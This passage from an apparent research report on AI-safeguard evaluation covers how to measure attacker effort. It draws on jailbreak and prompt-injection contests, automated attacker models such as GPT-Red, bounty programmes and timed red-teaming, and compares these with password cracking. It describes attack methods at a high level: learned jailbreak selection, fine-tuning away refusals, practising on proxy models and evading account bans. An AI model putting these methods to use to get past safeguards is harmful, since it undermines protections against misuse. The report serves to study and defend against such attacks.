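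The contest's results look very different when counted by submission. With a defence in place, between 0% and 44% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model and the defence. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, the rate was higher with the defence than without it. This is probably because different people, or people with more practice, attacked the defended version, since the defences are unlikely to have helped attackers that often. The success rate per submission therefore depends on the attackers as much as on the model and the defence.

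A larger contest shows the same thing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. The success rate ranged from one in 200 for Claude Opus 4.5 to about one in 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the overall rate may not match that of either typical contestants or dangerous ones.

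Successes in this contest rose in proportion to attempts, with no sign of the slowdown that usually appears in ASR@N. The two patterns are compatible because Dziemian and colleagues counted every distinct successful attack, including attacks on scenarios that somebody had already broken. Total successes can therefore keep rising linearly long after attackers have stopped breaking new scenarios.

### Attackers weaker or stronger than the target

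Human skill is hard to vary in a controlled way, so Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as the attackers in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four jailbreak methods that imitate human tactics such as role-play and persuasion. They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. For each pair, they took the most successful method and allowed up to 25 attempts per request.

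Models with higher scores were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the typical relationship was

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73\,[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)] - 0.79,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x)$ is the natural logarithm of the odds $x/(1-x)$. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. The formula predicts that such an attacker would break 68% of requests on a target that scored 40%, 31% on an equal, 9% on a target that scored 80% and 2% on one that scored 90%.

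Because the formula depends on the gap between attacker and target, a model can become less robust without changing. If the best freely available attacker improved from 62% to 80%, its predicted success against the target that scores 80% would rise from 9% to 31%. A report of a robustness curve should therefore include a date as well as a description of the attacker.

Panfilov and colleagues also forecast how human red-teamers would fare. They assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the exam, and the formula then predicts success on about 30% of requests against a model that scores 90% and 11% against one that scores 95%. This forecast is much less reliable. Raising the model's score from 95% to 98% would cut the predicted success from 11% to 2%, but a few badly written questions could account for that three-point difference. Nobody has shown that a person's exam score predicts skill at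 jailbreaking. Among the models, success correlated more strongly with scores in social sciences such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which these automated attacks don't do.

Safety training can matter more to a model's robustness than general ability. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left all four out of the forecast. They also warn that training a weak model specifically to attack might make it a much stronger attacker than would be expected from its score.

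### Choosing a jailbreak and asking a useful question

Skill at getting past a model differs from skill in the harmful field, and Anthropic's draft severity scale distinguishes between the two. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tried to supply both to a hypothetical beginner. They gathered 70 known jailbreaks and 11,279 harmful questions into a collection called FrankensteinBench and used it to test 15 open models.

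For the first skill, a program learned which jailbreaks work. It tries one jailbreak on each practice question, checks whether it worked, and adjusts how often it will choose that jailbreak. Trying all 70 on each of the 9,036 practice questions would take over 630,000 queries, but this method needs only about 9,000. Learning helped most where the best choice was unusual. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, one of the best jailbreaks overall succeeded only 6% of the time, while the program reached 49%. With five tries per question, the best version of the program averaged 97% across the 15 models. Like FAR.AI's expert, it made better use of existing techniques without inventing any.

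For the second skill, Shukla and colleagues sorted questions into simple ones that anyone could ask and complex ones that use technical language. Without any jailbreak, models gave harmful answers to 39% of the simple questions and 50% of the complex ones. With jailbreaks, the difference averaged about 9 percentage points and reached 26 for some. A language model wrote many of the complex questions, so a beginner might not need the expertise to phrase them.

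This is decent evidence that software can replace some skill at jailbreaking, but weaker evidence that it can replace skill in the harmful field. Shukla and colleagues compared averages for the two groups of questions rather than matched pairs, so some of the difference may come from the questions' topics. More importantly, no beginners took part. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful, but a beginner who can't write a technical question may not be able to follow a technical answer or notice that it is wrong.

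Commercial models were also harder to attack. After practising on a small Llama model, the program succeeded on only 21% of questions against xAI's Grok, and the result varied with the settings and the time of day.

### GPT-Red and the value of an expert

Standards such as Common Criteria treat "expert" as a fixed level of skill, which made sense when the only way to get expertise was to learn it or hire it. It may not make sense for much longer, because attackers may also be able to get expertise from models like GPT-Red, the OpenAI model that wrote some of the attacks on Astra.

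In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacking model against a varied group of other models, which learned to resist at the same time. Training used about as much compute as OpenAI had recently spent on reinforcement learning for a production GPT-5 model. Many attacks that an early version found for one target failed on others, which suggests it had learned to tailor them. At least for attacks on language models, this undermines Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptation can't be automated.

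OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, compared with 13% for humans. The two numbers may not measure the same thing. Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average attack success, not the share of scenarios broken. The human figure is also higher than the success rate per attempt on any model in the original contest, so OpenAI must have calculated it differently.

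Access also explains some of the gap. GPT-Red tests its attacks on the target before submitting one, and its testing tool can return the target's full sequence of actions, its token probabilities (how likely it was to produce each word or part of a word) and feedback from judging models. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better with the testing tool, and GPT-Red did better still. So only GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 with the tool is clearly due to special training.

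Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of kinds of attack that it would not produce. It was also trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks that span several exchanges. Outsiders can't use it because OpenAI keeps it in-house.

Still, a model like this turns expertise into something an attacker can copy. The experts who attacked the picture-based defence cost about $139 an hour, so doubling their hours would have roughly doubled the cost. An attacking model is very expensive to train, but each attack then costs little. If criminals obtained one, a beginner with the model might be more dangerous than an expert without it, and the points a standard awards for "expert" would mean little. A tester can deal with this by stating which tools the human attackers used and retesting when better ones appear.

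Success against one attacker is also weak evidence of success against another. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. Wallace and colleagues held some especially strong attacks and unfamiliar scenarios out of training, and GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, depending on the test set. Noise in the scoring accounts for some of the failures, but a forecast based on the 0.05% rate would be far too optimistic about an unfamiliar attacker.

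### Does access change the curve?

More access could help an attacker in two ways. It might let them reach the same success rate with fewer queries, or it might make attacks possible that no number of queries would have achieved. If extra access only saves queries, then

$$S_{\text{more}}(N) = S_{\text{less}}(cN),$$

where $S(N)$ is the success rate after $N$ queries and $c$ is the number of queries with less access that one query with more access replaces. The attacker is simply further along the same curve. An evaluator who has measured $c$ once can convert between the two kinds of access.

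Extra feedback seems to cut the number of queries an attacker needs by a roughly constant factor, $c$. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, access to token probabilities cut the number about tenfold, which makes $c$ about 10, and seeing the model's reasoning cut it further. Nobody has shown that the same $c$ applies to the most resistant requests, which may be the ones a serious attacker cares about.

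In one experiment, knowledge of the defence's design appears to have raised the attack's success rate beyond what more queries would have achieved. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. Nasr and colleagues' search beat it in 76% of cases on Llama without information about this design and in 95% with it. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so more queries probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

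Access to the weights makes the most difference to what an attacker can do. According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), it lets them calculate gradients, edit the model's parameters and alter its internal activity as it runs. However, Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommended attacks that work directly on text.

Being able to edit the model matters much more. Panfilov and colleagues needed attacker models that wouldn't refuse, so they removed the safeguards from 22 open models by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. The models kept their general abilities. Someone who does this only has to retrain the model once and can then ask directly, without a jailbreak. Later harmful answers take no more effort than the first, and the developer can't see the requests, ban the user or fix the weakness. A curve of success over the number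 of attempts on the original model therefore doesn't predict how much effort this attacker needs.

The number of attempts can still matter when an attacker has the weights but doesn't edit them. *Activation Surgery* (2026) describes an attack that alters a model's internal activity but not the prompt. On requests about cyberattacks, allowing up to three tries instead of one raised its success rate from 39.8% to 69.1%. The rate would have reached 78% if every request had been equally hard and the tries independent. Repeated tries usually fall short in this way, but the first-try success rate here was much higher than usual. The extra tries didn't necessarily make the answers more usable.

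Fine-tuning through a company's own service would give an attacker more access than prompts alone but less than having the weights. The customer could change the model's behaviour without seeing the weights, while the company could inspect the training examples and withdraw the fine-tuned model. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) notes that attacks through training are often impossible on proprietary models because users don't have the necessary access. Once a company offers fine-tuning, tests that used only prompts no longer cover everything its customers can do.

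### Limits on real accounts

Testers often have more freedom than an attacker with an ordinary account. Wallace and colleagues left out the protections around the model in one test, which they say inflates the success rate compared with that of real attackers. Dziemian and colleagues' contestants could read the conversation they were trying to hijack, which an outsider usually couldn't.

Bans can change the cost of an attack a great deal. Suppose each query costs $q$ dollars, a new account costs $A$, and the company bans an account after $B$ suspicious queries. If every query looks suspicious, $N$ queries cost about

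$$N\left(q + \frac{A}{B}\right).$$

At one cent per query, an 800-query search costs $8 if no accounts are banned. If accounts cost $10 each and last for 50 suspicious queries, the search needs 16 accounts and costs $168, about 95% of it for accounts. At that rate, the 9,000 practice queries made by Shukla and colleagues' program would use up about 180 accounts. Under a rate limit of 100 queries a day, they would take three months. An identity check raises the price of an account, $A$, while better detection lowers the number of suspicious queries it lasts, $B$.

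The formula assumes that the company doesn't link the accounts. If it does, the attack may end early however much money the attacker has. The formula also assumes that the attacker practises on the company's service, but an attacker can practise elsewhere. Shukla and colleagues let their program practise on one of Google's open Gemma models, with 12 billion parameters, and then attacked the 27-billion-parameter version. The program succeeded 87% of the time, only two percentage points less than when it had practised on the larger model itself.

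OpenAI's researchers used a simulation in the same way, giving GPT-Red a copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on the copy, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The real machine's owner could have counted only the final messages, and not the practice on the copy, which was most of the work.

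Identity checks also determine which safeguards a person faces. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that researchers in OpenAI's TAC programme get more detailed answers from GPT-5.5 about how hackers might attack a system, including sample malware. OpenAI requires separate approval for its most advanced cybersecurity models, according to its developer documentation page *Daybreak Red*. This lets the company restrict unverified users without obstructing defenders. But a refusal rate measured on an ordinary account doesn't apply to an attacker who steals an approved account or lies to get one. For that attacker, the relevant effort is what it takes to pass the check or take over the account.

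### Which kinds of effort can replace each other

Extra attempts can make up for poor judgement. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacking model the same and changed the judge, the model that picked the attacker's most promising prompt. A better judge raised the success rate when the attacker could send only one prompt, but made almost no difference when it could send all 25. The attacker's judgement therefore matters more when a company allows few retries.

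Extra attempts are a poor substitute for skill on hard targets. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. No single ratio of attempts can express this difference in skill, because the weaker attacker needed about the same effort at first and might have needed an unlimited amount later. An evaluator who compared them only on the easy scenarios would have concluded that GPT-Red's special training gave it no advantage.

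Some advantages help only in combination. Token probabilities, for example, are useful only to an attacker who adapts to the replies. Wallace and colleagues also found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker that learned from each reply did better than one that made independent attempts, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose. A curve for independent attempts would therefore underestimate the adaptive attacker's success most at high numbers of queries, where forecasters have the least data.

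The choice of axis can reverse a comparison. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people as a group needed fewer queries than the automated search. But they write prompts much more slowly, so the search might do better if success were plotted against hours. Neither plot would include the effort of recruiting several hundred volunteers.

Four kinds of effort at three levels each give 81 combinations, so testing them all would take a lot of work. An evaluator can do less by starting with the strongest attacker that the company worries about, one who is skilled and adaptive, knows the defence and can make many queries. If that attacker fails after a serious effort, weaker ones will probably fail too. If the attacker succeeds, the evaluator can remove one advantage at a time and repeat the test. The comparison of GPT-5.5 with and without the ability to test its attacks removed one such advantage,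 and showed that much of the model's apparently superhuman skill came from being allowed to practise.

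## Timed red-teaming and bug bounties

Evaluators can also measure effort by timing how long people take to defeat a safeguard. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using a deliberately simple safeguard. One language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. Contractors tried to write an injury that the classifier would accept. The researchers trained the classifier on the successful attacks, and contractors then attacked it again. The table gives the average time to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

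| Classifier | Without a tool | With a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After training on attacks | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool, a fairly simple piece of software, highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. Training the classifier on attacks roughly doubled the time contractors needed to beat it, with or without the tool. But the tool offset most of that gain, since a contractor using it beat the trained classifier in 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes to beat the original classifier unaided.

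Training made no difference on ordinary stories, where both classifiers missed 2 of 2,447 injuries (less than 0.1%). But a contractor could find a failure of the original classifier in 20 minutes, and training doubled that time. The error rate on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor substitute for timing an attacker.

The time it takes to find a failure doesn't measure how serious the failure is. The injuries that got past the trained classifier tended to be less blatant, and many were borderline. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched in different ways.

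Still, the experiment was a fair comparison, and more careful than most tests of commercial models. Ziegler and colleagues also found a doubling in a larger test with the tool, in which they randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without revealing which one it was. They divided the total time by the number of successes, so unsuccessful hours counted too.

### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

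The best-known times for commercial models come from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Jailbreaking one model took ten minutes, while jailbreaking another released six months later took over seven hours, a 40-fold increase. The two times are only loosely comparable. Both tests concerned biological misuse and ended with similarly effective universal jailbreaks, but the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness on the earlier model, whereas on the later one the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. The ten minutes don't include the work of discovering that public weakness.

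Each time is also a single observation, and luck could account for a lot of the difference. Suppose that every minute of searching has the same chance of success. If the later model really takes $r$ times as long on average, the chance that the observed ratio is at most $xr$ is

$$\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

So 95% of observed ratios fall between $r/39$ and $39r$. An observed ratio of 40 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. Expert work is probably less random than this, so the real uncertainty should be smaller, but finding out how much smaller would require repeating the tests.

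The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends heavily on the subject of the request. On one model, AISI needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies sometimes add monitoring for a single category of request, which leaves the others much easier to jailbreak. AISI adds that a category with few innocent uses may be easier to block without hindering honest users.

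AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, about as long as the harder biology test took, although one might expect weaker protection for cybersecurity because it has many innocent uses. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. Timm and colleagues had found none for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,500 ready-made attacks. The two teams may not have faced identical safeguards, but the obvious explanation is that experts who can adapt to a defence find jailbreaks that a fixed list of attacks misses.

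AISI's most recent tests, reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), don't continue this series. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do, so its testers didn't need to jailbreak them.

### What an hour measures

AISI's seven hours exclude the time the expert had spent learning to jailbreak models, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer. Experts also reuse their techniques and software from one test to the next. If a team has become three times as fast since its last test, and the new model takes it 40 times as long to break as the old one did, an attacker whose skill hadn't changed would need 120 times as long. Hours can therefore understate how much safeguards have improved. They can also overstate it, for instance if a company has blocked only the team's favourite techniques and an attacker using others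 would get through quickly.

Timing the same team on both models in the same week wouldn't solve this, because the team already knows how to break the older one. An evaluator would need new testers and would have to assign them to the two models at random, as Ziegler and colleagues did. This requires far more tester time when a success takes a day than when it takes 20 minutes.

Inside information and exemptions from bans also let testers get more done in an hour than outsiders can. And it is getting harder to define an hour of work. An expert who sets up an automated search and leaves it running overnight might log ten minutes or twelve hours, depending on how the evaluator counts time. If the attack comes mostly from the search, the number of attempts or the compute used would measure effort better than the expert's time. A published time is most useful if the evaluator also lists the tools,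 feedback and earlier jailbreaks that the testers started with.

### Anthropic's first bounty

In a bounty programme, a large group of people tests the system instead of a few experts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran for about two months to test new filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters are classifiers that check both prompts and replies. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

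Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Anthropic offered participants up to $15,000 per jailbreak for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Participants knew how the system worked and, for most of the programme, could submit a second time after learning which of their answers had passed.

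None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and participant surveys, and warn that self-reported hours may have made the estimate too high. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. The same time would have cost roughly $656,000 at the rate for the experts who attacked the picture-based defence, which was about $139 an hour.

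The result of zero depends on the definition of success. Nine reports answered more than six questions in at least half the usual detail. Under Timm and colleagues' 75% rule, a report that answered eight of the ten questions would have counted as a universal jailbreak. The system looks stronger if only fully detailed answers count, since no report then answered more than five questions and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

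One report did seem to answer everything, but a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply as harmful. Sharma and colleagues left this report out because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed.

The scoring also made some attacks look better than they were. In many of the highest-scoring reports, attackers had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or had drawn out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right topics. Attackers succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in over 30, so a different set of ten questions might have given quite a different result.

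The biggest reservation is that the system the participants attacked refused too much to be sold, including about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic later built a version to block chemical weapons requests that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the tests of it in the paper used automated attacks rather than thousands of hours of human effort.

### The public demo

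For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack an online system guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt, over more than 300,000 chat interactions. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, one level at a time, and an automated grader told them whether they had passed.

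Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak, which needed changes for some questions and required the attacker to supply parts of the last answer. The other two got all eight answers with jailbreaks that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

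The figure of 339 may leave out many people who tried. Anthropic's chart shows that exactly 339 people passed the first level, so the count seems to exclude anyone who got stuck there. If the 3,700 hours exclude their time too, the success rate per hour was lower than it appears.

The results don't show whether the demo system or the prototype was harder to break, even though testers broke only the demo system. If the average rate was one success per 3,700 hours for both, testers would still have had a 28% chance of finding nothing in the prototype's 4,720 hours.

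Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later version of the filters, which needs much less compute, for over 1,700 hours. No attack got answers to all eight of their questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But hours of human effort don't cover every kind of attacker. AISI's automated attack, which cost about $330 to run, later defeated Anthropic's classifiers.

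### From 3,700 hours to 100,000

A company with millions of users needs to know what will happen when many more people try. Suppose the public spends 100,000 hours attacking the demo system, and every hour has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. One find in 3,700 hours then implies

$$\frac{100{,}000}{3{,}700}\approx 27$$

finds. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single success. If the expected number of finds in a test is $\mu$, the chance of seeing at most one is

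$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu),$$

which falls to 5% when $\mu$ is about 4.74. The demo is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 4.74 finds per 3,700 hours, or 128 per 100,000 hours. The table repeats the calculation for the other tests and for looser definitions of success.

| Test and definition of success | Finds | Hours | Finds expected in 100,000 hours | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
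| First bounty, all ten questions at half detail | 0 | 4,720 | 0 | 63 |
| Demo, universal jailbreaks only | 1 | 3,700 | 27 | 128 |
| Demo, including the borderline case | 2 | 3,700 | 54 | 170 |
| Demo, everyone who cleared all levels | 4 | 3,700 | 108 | 247 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, all eight questions | 0 | 1,700 | 0 | 176 |

Nobody broke the newest system, but its upper bound for universal jailbreaks is higher than the demo system's because testers spent less than half as long on it. A claim that "nobody succeeded" means little without the number of hours of testing.

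Ruling out rare successes is also expensive. To be 95% confident that 100,000 public hours would produce less than one find on average, testers would have to spend about 300,000 hours without finding anything. At $139 an hour, that would cost around $42 million. No company is likely to pay this for every new model, so a bounty can't show that a widely used system will withstand attacks.

A timed test can more easily show that a system won't withstand real attacks than that it will. The 95% lower bound for the demo is about 1.4 finds in 100,000 hours. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one find in 100,000 hours is 75%. If the finder shares the jailbreak, others can use it, so it hardly matters whether 26 other people would have found one too.

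### Why hours are not interchangeable

All these figures assume that every hour is worth the same, and the demo itself gives a reason for doubt. If participants had worked equally hard all week and every hour had been equally productive, the chance that all four winners would finish in the last two of seven days would be

$$\left(\frac{2}{7}\right)^4\approx 0.7\%.$$

People probably needed several days to learn how the filters behaved and work up through the levels. The prizes may also have attracted more people, or more skilled ones, from the third day on. Either way, an hour on day six seems to have been more productive than an hour on day one, so a forecast from a one-week test could be too low for a system that stays online for a year.

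There is also evidence that long searches become less productive. Maillart and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied public bounty programmes for software flaws. They found that a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same program dropped faster than any realistic increase in rewards could offset. Hunters therefore had a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws were still available. An organisation that wants to find more flaws does better by attracting new people, who bring different knowledge, than by keeping the same people searching.

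These findings fit together if each person has a limited stock of ideas and needs time to work through it. Participants in the demo spent about 11 hours each on average. At that rate, 100,000 hours could come from around 9,200 people, and 27 finds would be a plausible guess. If the hours came from the same 339 people, each would work 295 hours, and most would run out of ideas long before the end.

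The average also hides large differences in skill. If a few skilled people dominate jailbreak bounties, as they did in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, a forecast should depend mainly on how many such people will attack the system, and much less on the total hours everyone else spends.

Real attackers would find some things harder than the participants did. Anthropic points out that its grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

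On the other hand, Sharma and colleagues paid participants as soon as the answers they obtained reached half the usual detail, so participants had little reason to look for anything better. A determined attacker might keep trying, or could wait for better tools. The table also mostly counts universal jailbreaks, but some attackers might need only a few answers.

The 27-hour figure is safest to use as a rough forecast for a similar crowd attacking the same unchanging system. For anyone else, the number of hours is too crude without a description of who is attacking and how the company responds.

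### Bounties and contests with more successes

Rewarding smaller successes is one way to get better statistics. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people attack models in many separate scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues analysed one that produced thousands of successful attacks, so its result depends much less on luck than one based on a single universal jailbreak, although it still depends on who takes part.

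AISI used attacks from another of the company's contests, the Agent Security Challenge, to check whether more capable models are harder to break. A model's score on a difficult science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. By contrast, Panfilov and colleagues found that models with higher exam scores were generally harder to break. But they used automated attackers and included small, weak models, and a wider range of ability makes a relationship easier to see. AISI thinks a model's robustness depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into defences, which would fit Panfilov and colleagues' finding that early Llama models were unusually robust.

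OpenAI's biology bounty is closer to Anthropic's first programme. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a bounty for GPT-5.5 into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants must describe their experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Their jailbreak has to defeat a set biosafety challenge, though the company may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

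The announcement doesn't give results, the number of participants or the hours they spent, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate or tell why OpenAI doubled the reward. It might have done so because nobody had claimed the old one, because several people had and it wanted more, or because it now considers such a jailbreak more dangerous. A company could clear this up by publishing the number of active participants, their hours and the number of rewards paid, without revealing any jailbreak.

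OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for ways of abusing its products that could cause real harm, even if they don't qualify as security vulnerabilities.

### Reading security from a price

Measuring effort in money might avoid some of the problems with measuring it in hours. In *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring security by the price of a new flaw. The developer offers a reward and raises it until somebody reports one. If a reward of $50,000 goes unclaimed, finding a flaw probably costs more than $50,000 for everyone who knows about the offer and would accept it. The price covers skill, tools and time, so nobody has to decide how many novice hours equal an expert hour.

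An unclaimed reward puts a lower bound on the cost of an attack only if bug hunters can take part and want the money. OpenAI's biology programme admits only the applicants it selects, so an unclaimed reward there would set no lower bound for anyone it turned away. A reward may also go unclaimed because someone found the flaw and kept it or sold it to someone else.

The price paid for a jailbreak can be far below the cost of the average effort needed to find one. In Anthropic's demo, somebody found a universal jailbreak for a $20,000 prize. If such a find takes 3,700 hours on average and an hour of expert work costs $139, hiring people to find one would cost about $514,000, or 26 times as much. The prize money came to about $15 per hour, and nearly all the participants got nothing. Many presumably took part for fun or reputation, or because they overestimated their chances.

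The prize may be the more useful of these two numbers for forecasting, because it is closer to the cost for the people best at the task, and a serious attacker could be one of them or hire one. The $514,000 includes the value of time spent by hundreds of people who had no real chance of succeeding.

A reward can also be used to check other estimates of attacker effort. At $139 an hour, OpenAI's $50,000 would pay for about 360 hours of work. If an outsider could break GPT-5.6's biology safeguards in the seven hours that AISI needed for a much earlier model, the reward would be worth over $7,000 an hour, and somebody should claim it almost immediately. If it stayed unclaimed for months, either the safeguards had become much stronger or the hunters lacked AISI's skill and access. Publishing the results would at least let outsiders see the discrepancy.

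Most bounties aren't prices in Schechter's sense, because the company sets them in advance and changes them for its own reasons. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported that OpenAI raised its maximum for security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it changed the rates again in November 2026. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can still earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report and loyalty to the programme.

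These rates mainly show how much OpenAI wants the reports, so they are a poor measure of security. Used that way, they would imply that OpenAI's products became four times harder to break on the day of the announcement, while the unchanged $100,000 maximum would imply no change at all.

### Payouts and the attacker's gain

Real sales have a similar problem, because the price of a flaw falls somewhere between what it cost to find and what it is worth to the buyer. According to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on WordPress sites, five times OpenAI's highest base reward. WordPress runs a large share of the world's websites, so buyers are paying for the number of possible victims as well as the difficulty of finding the flaw. If more sites used WordPress, the price might rise even though the software was no harder to break.

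An attack on OpenAI in July 2026 shows how little a payout can reveal about effort or gain. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron took over ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. To prove it without reading anything sensitive, they used one employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code. The attack combined a flaw in the image-processing software behind OpenAI's help forum with an error in the company's sign-on system. The researchers found the image flaw with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, which detected that the installed software lacked some existing security fixes.

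Three hackers went from initial discovery to OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours and spent under $3,000 on AI tokens, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026). OpenAI paid them $6,500. If the tokens cost the full $3,000, the remaining $3,500 would pay for about 25 hours of work at $139 an hour, shared between the three of them. The 72 hours also exclude the earlier work of researching AI companies, which they had started some months before, and of getting to know OpenAI's systems well, so the reward probably didn't cover their costs.

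The $6,500 reward also did not cover the whole attack. OpenAI said that its rules excluded the forum from testing, and that it had paid only for the flaw on its own side. Under the November rates, a critical flaw of this kind might have earned up to $30,000. OpenAI applied those rates retroactively to rewards from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron had been paid on 1 September, too early to qualify.

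A criminal could have gained far more than any of these sums. The three researchers could reach internal code, and potentially any service that an employee had connected to ChatGPT, such as email or Slack. Their route also bypassed the safeguards that jailbreak tests measure, because it never required a model to answer a forbidden question. An attacker who wanted OpenAI's code would have weighed the effort of getting in against the value of the code, and wouldn't have cared that the forum was out of scope.

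## Effort measures checked against real attackers in passwords and software flaws

Researchers have rarely compared forecasts of the effort needed to defeat an AI safeguard with what real attackers later did. They have made such comparisons for passwords and flaws in ordinary software. Widely used measures did badly in both fields, but researchers found others that did fairly well.

### Guess numbers and professional crackers

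A password's guess number is how many guesses a particular attack makes before reaching that password. The attack is usually a program that starts from dictionaries and leaked passwords and varies them, for example by adding digits. If the program runs out of guesses before reaching the password, the result is censored, meaning we know only that the guess number is at least the number of guesses made.

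Researchers had long assumed that such programs were a fair substitute for real attackers. Ur, Segreti and colleagues were the first to test this assumption, in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (2015). They hired KoreLogic, a company that recovers passwords for businesses, and compared its analysts with four automated tools. The table gives results for 3,000 passwords of at least eight characters that included lowercase letters, capitals, digits and symbols.

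| Attack | Share of passwords guessed |
|---|---|
| Hashcat, default rules | about 2% |
| John the Ripper, default rules | under 3% |
| John the Ripper, tuned | 29% |
| Hashcat, tuned | 30% |
| Any of four tuned tools, within 10<sup>13</sup> guesses | over 40% |
| Professionals, within 10<sup>14</sup> guesses | 44% |

Someone who ran either popular tool with its default rules would have concluded that at least 97% of these passwords were safe. The default rules ran out of guesses, much as a fixed list of jailbreaks does. Many published studies had used the tools this way.

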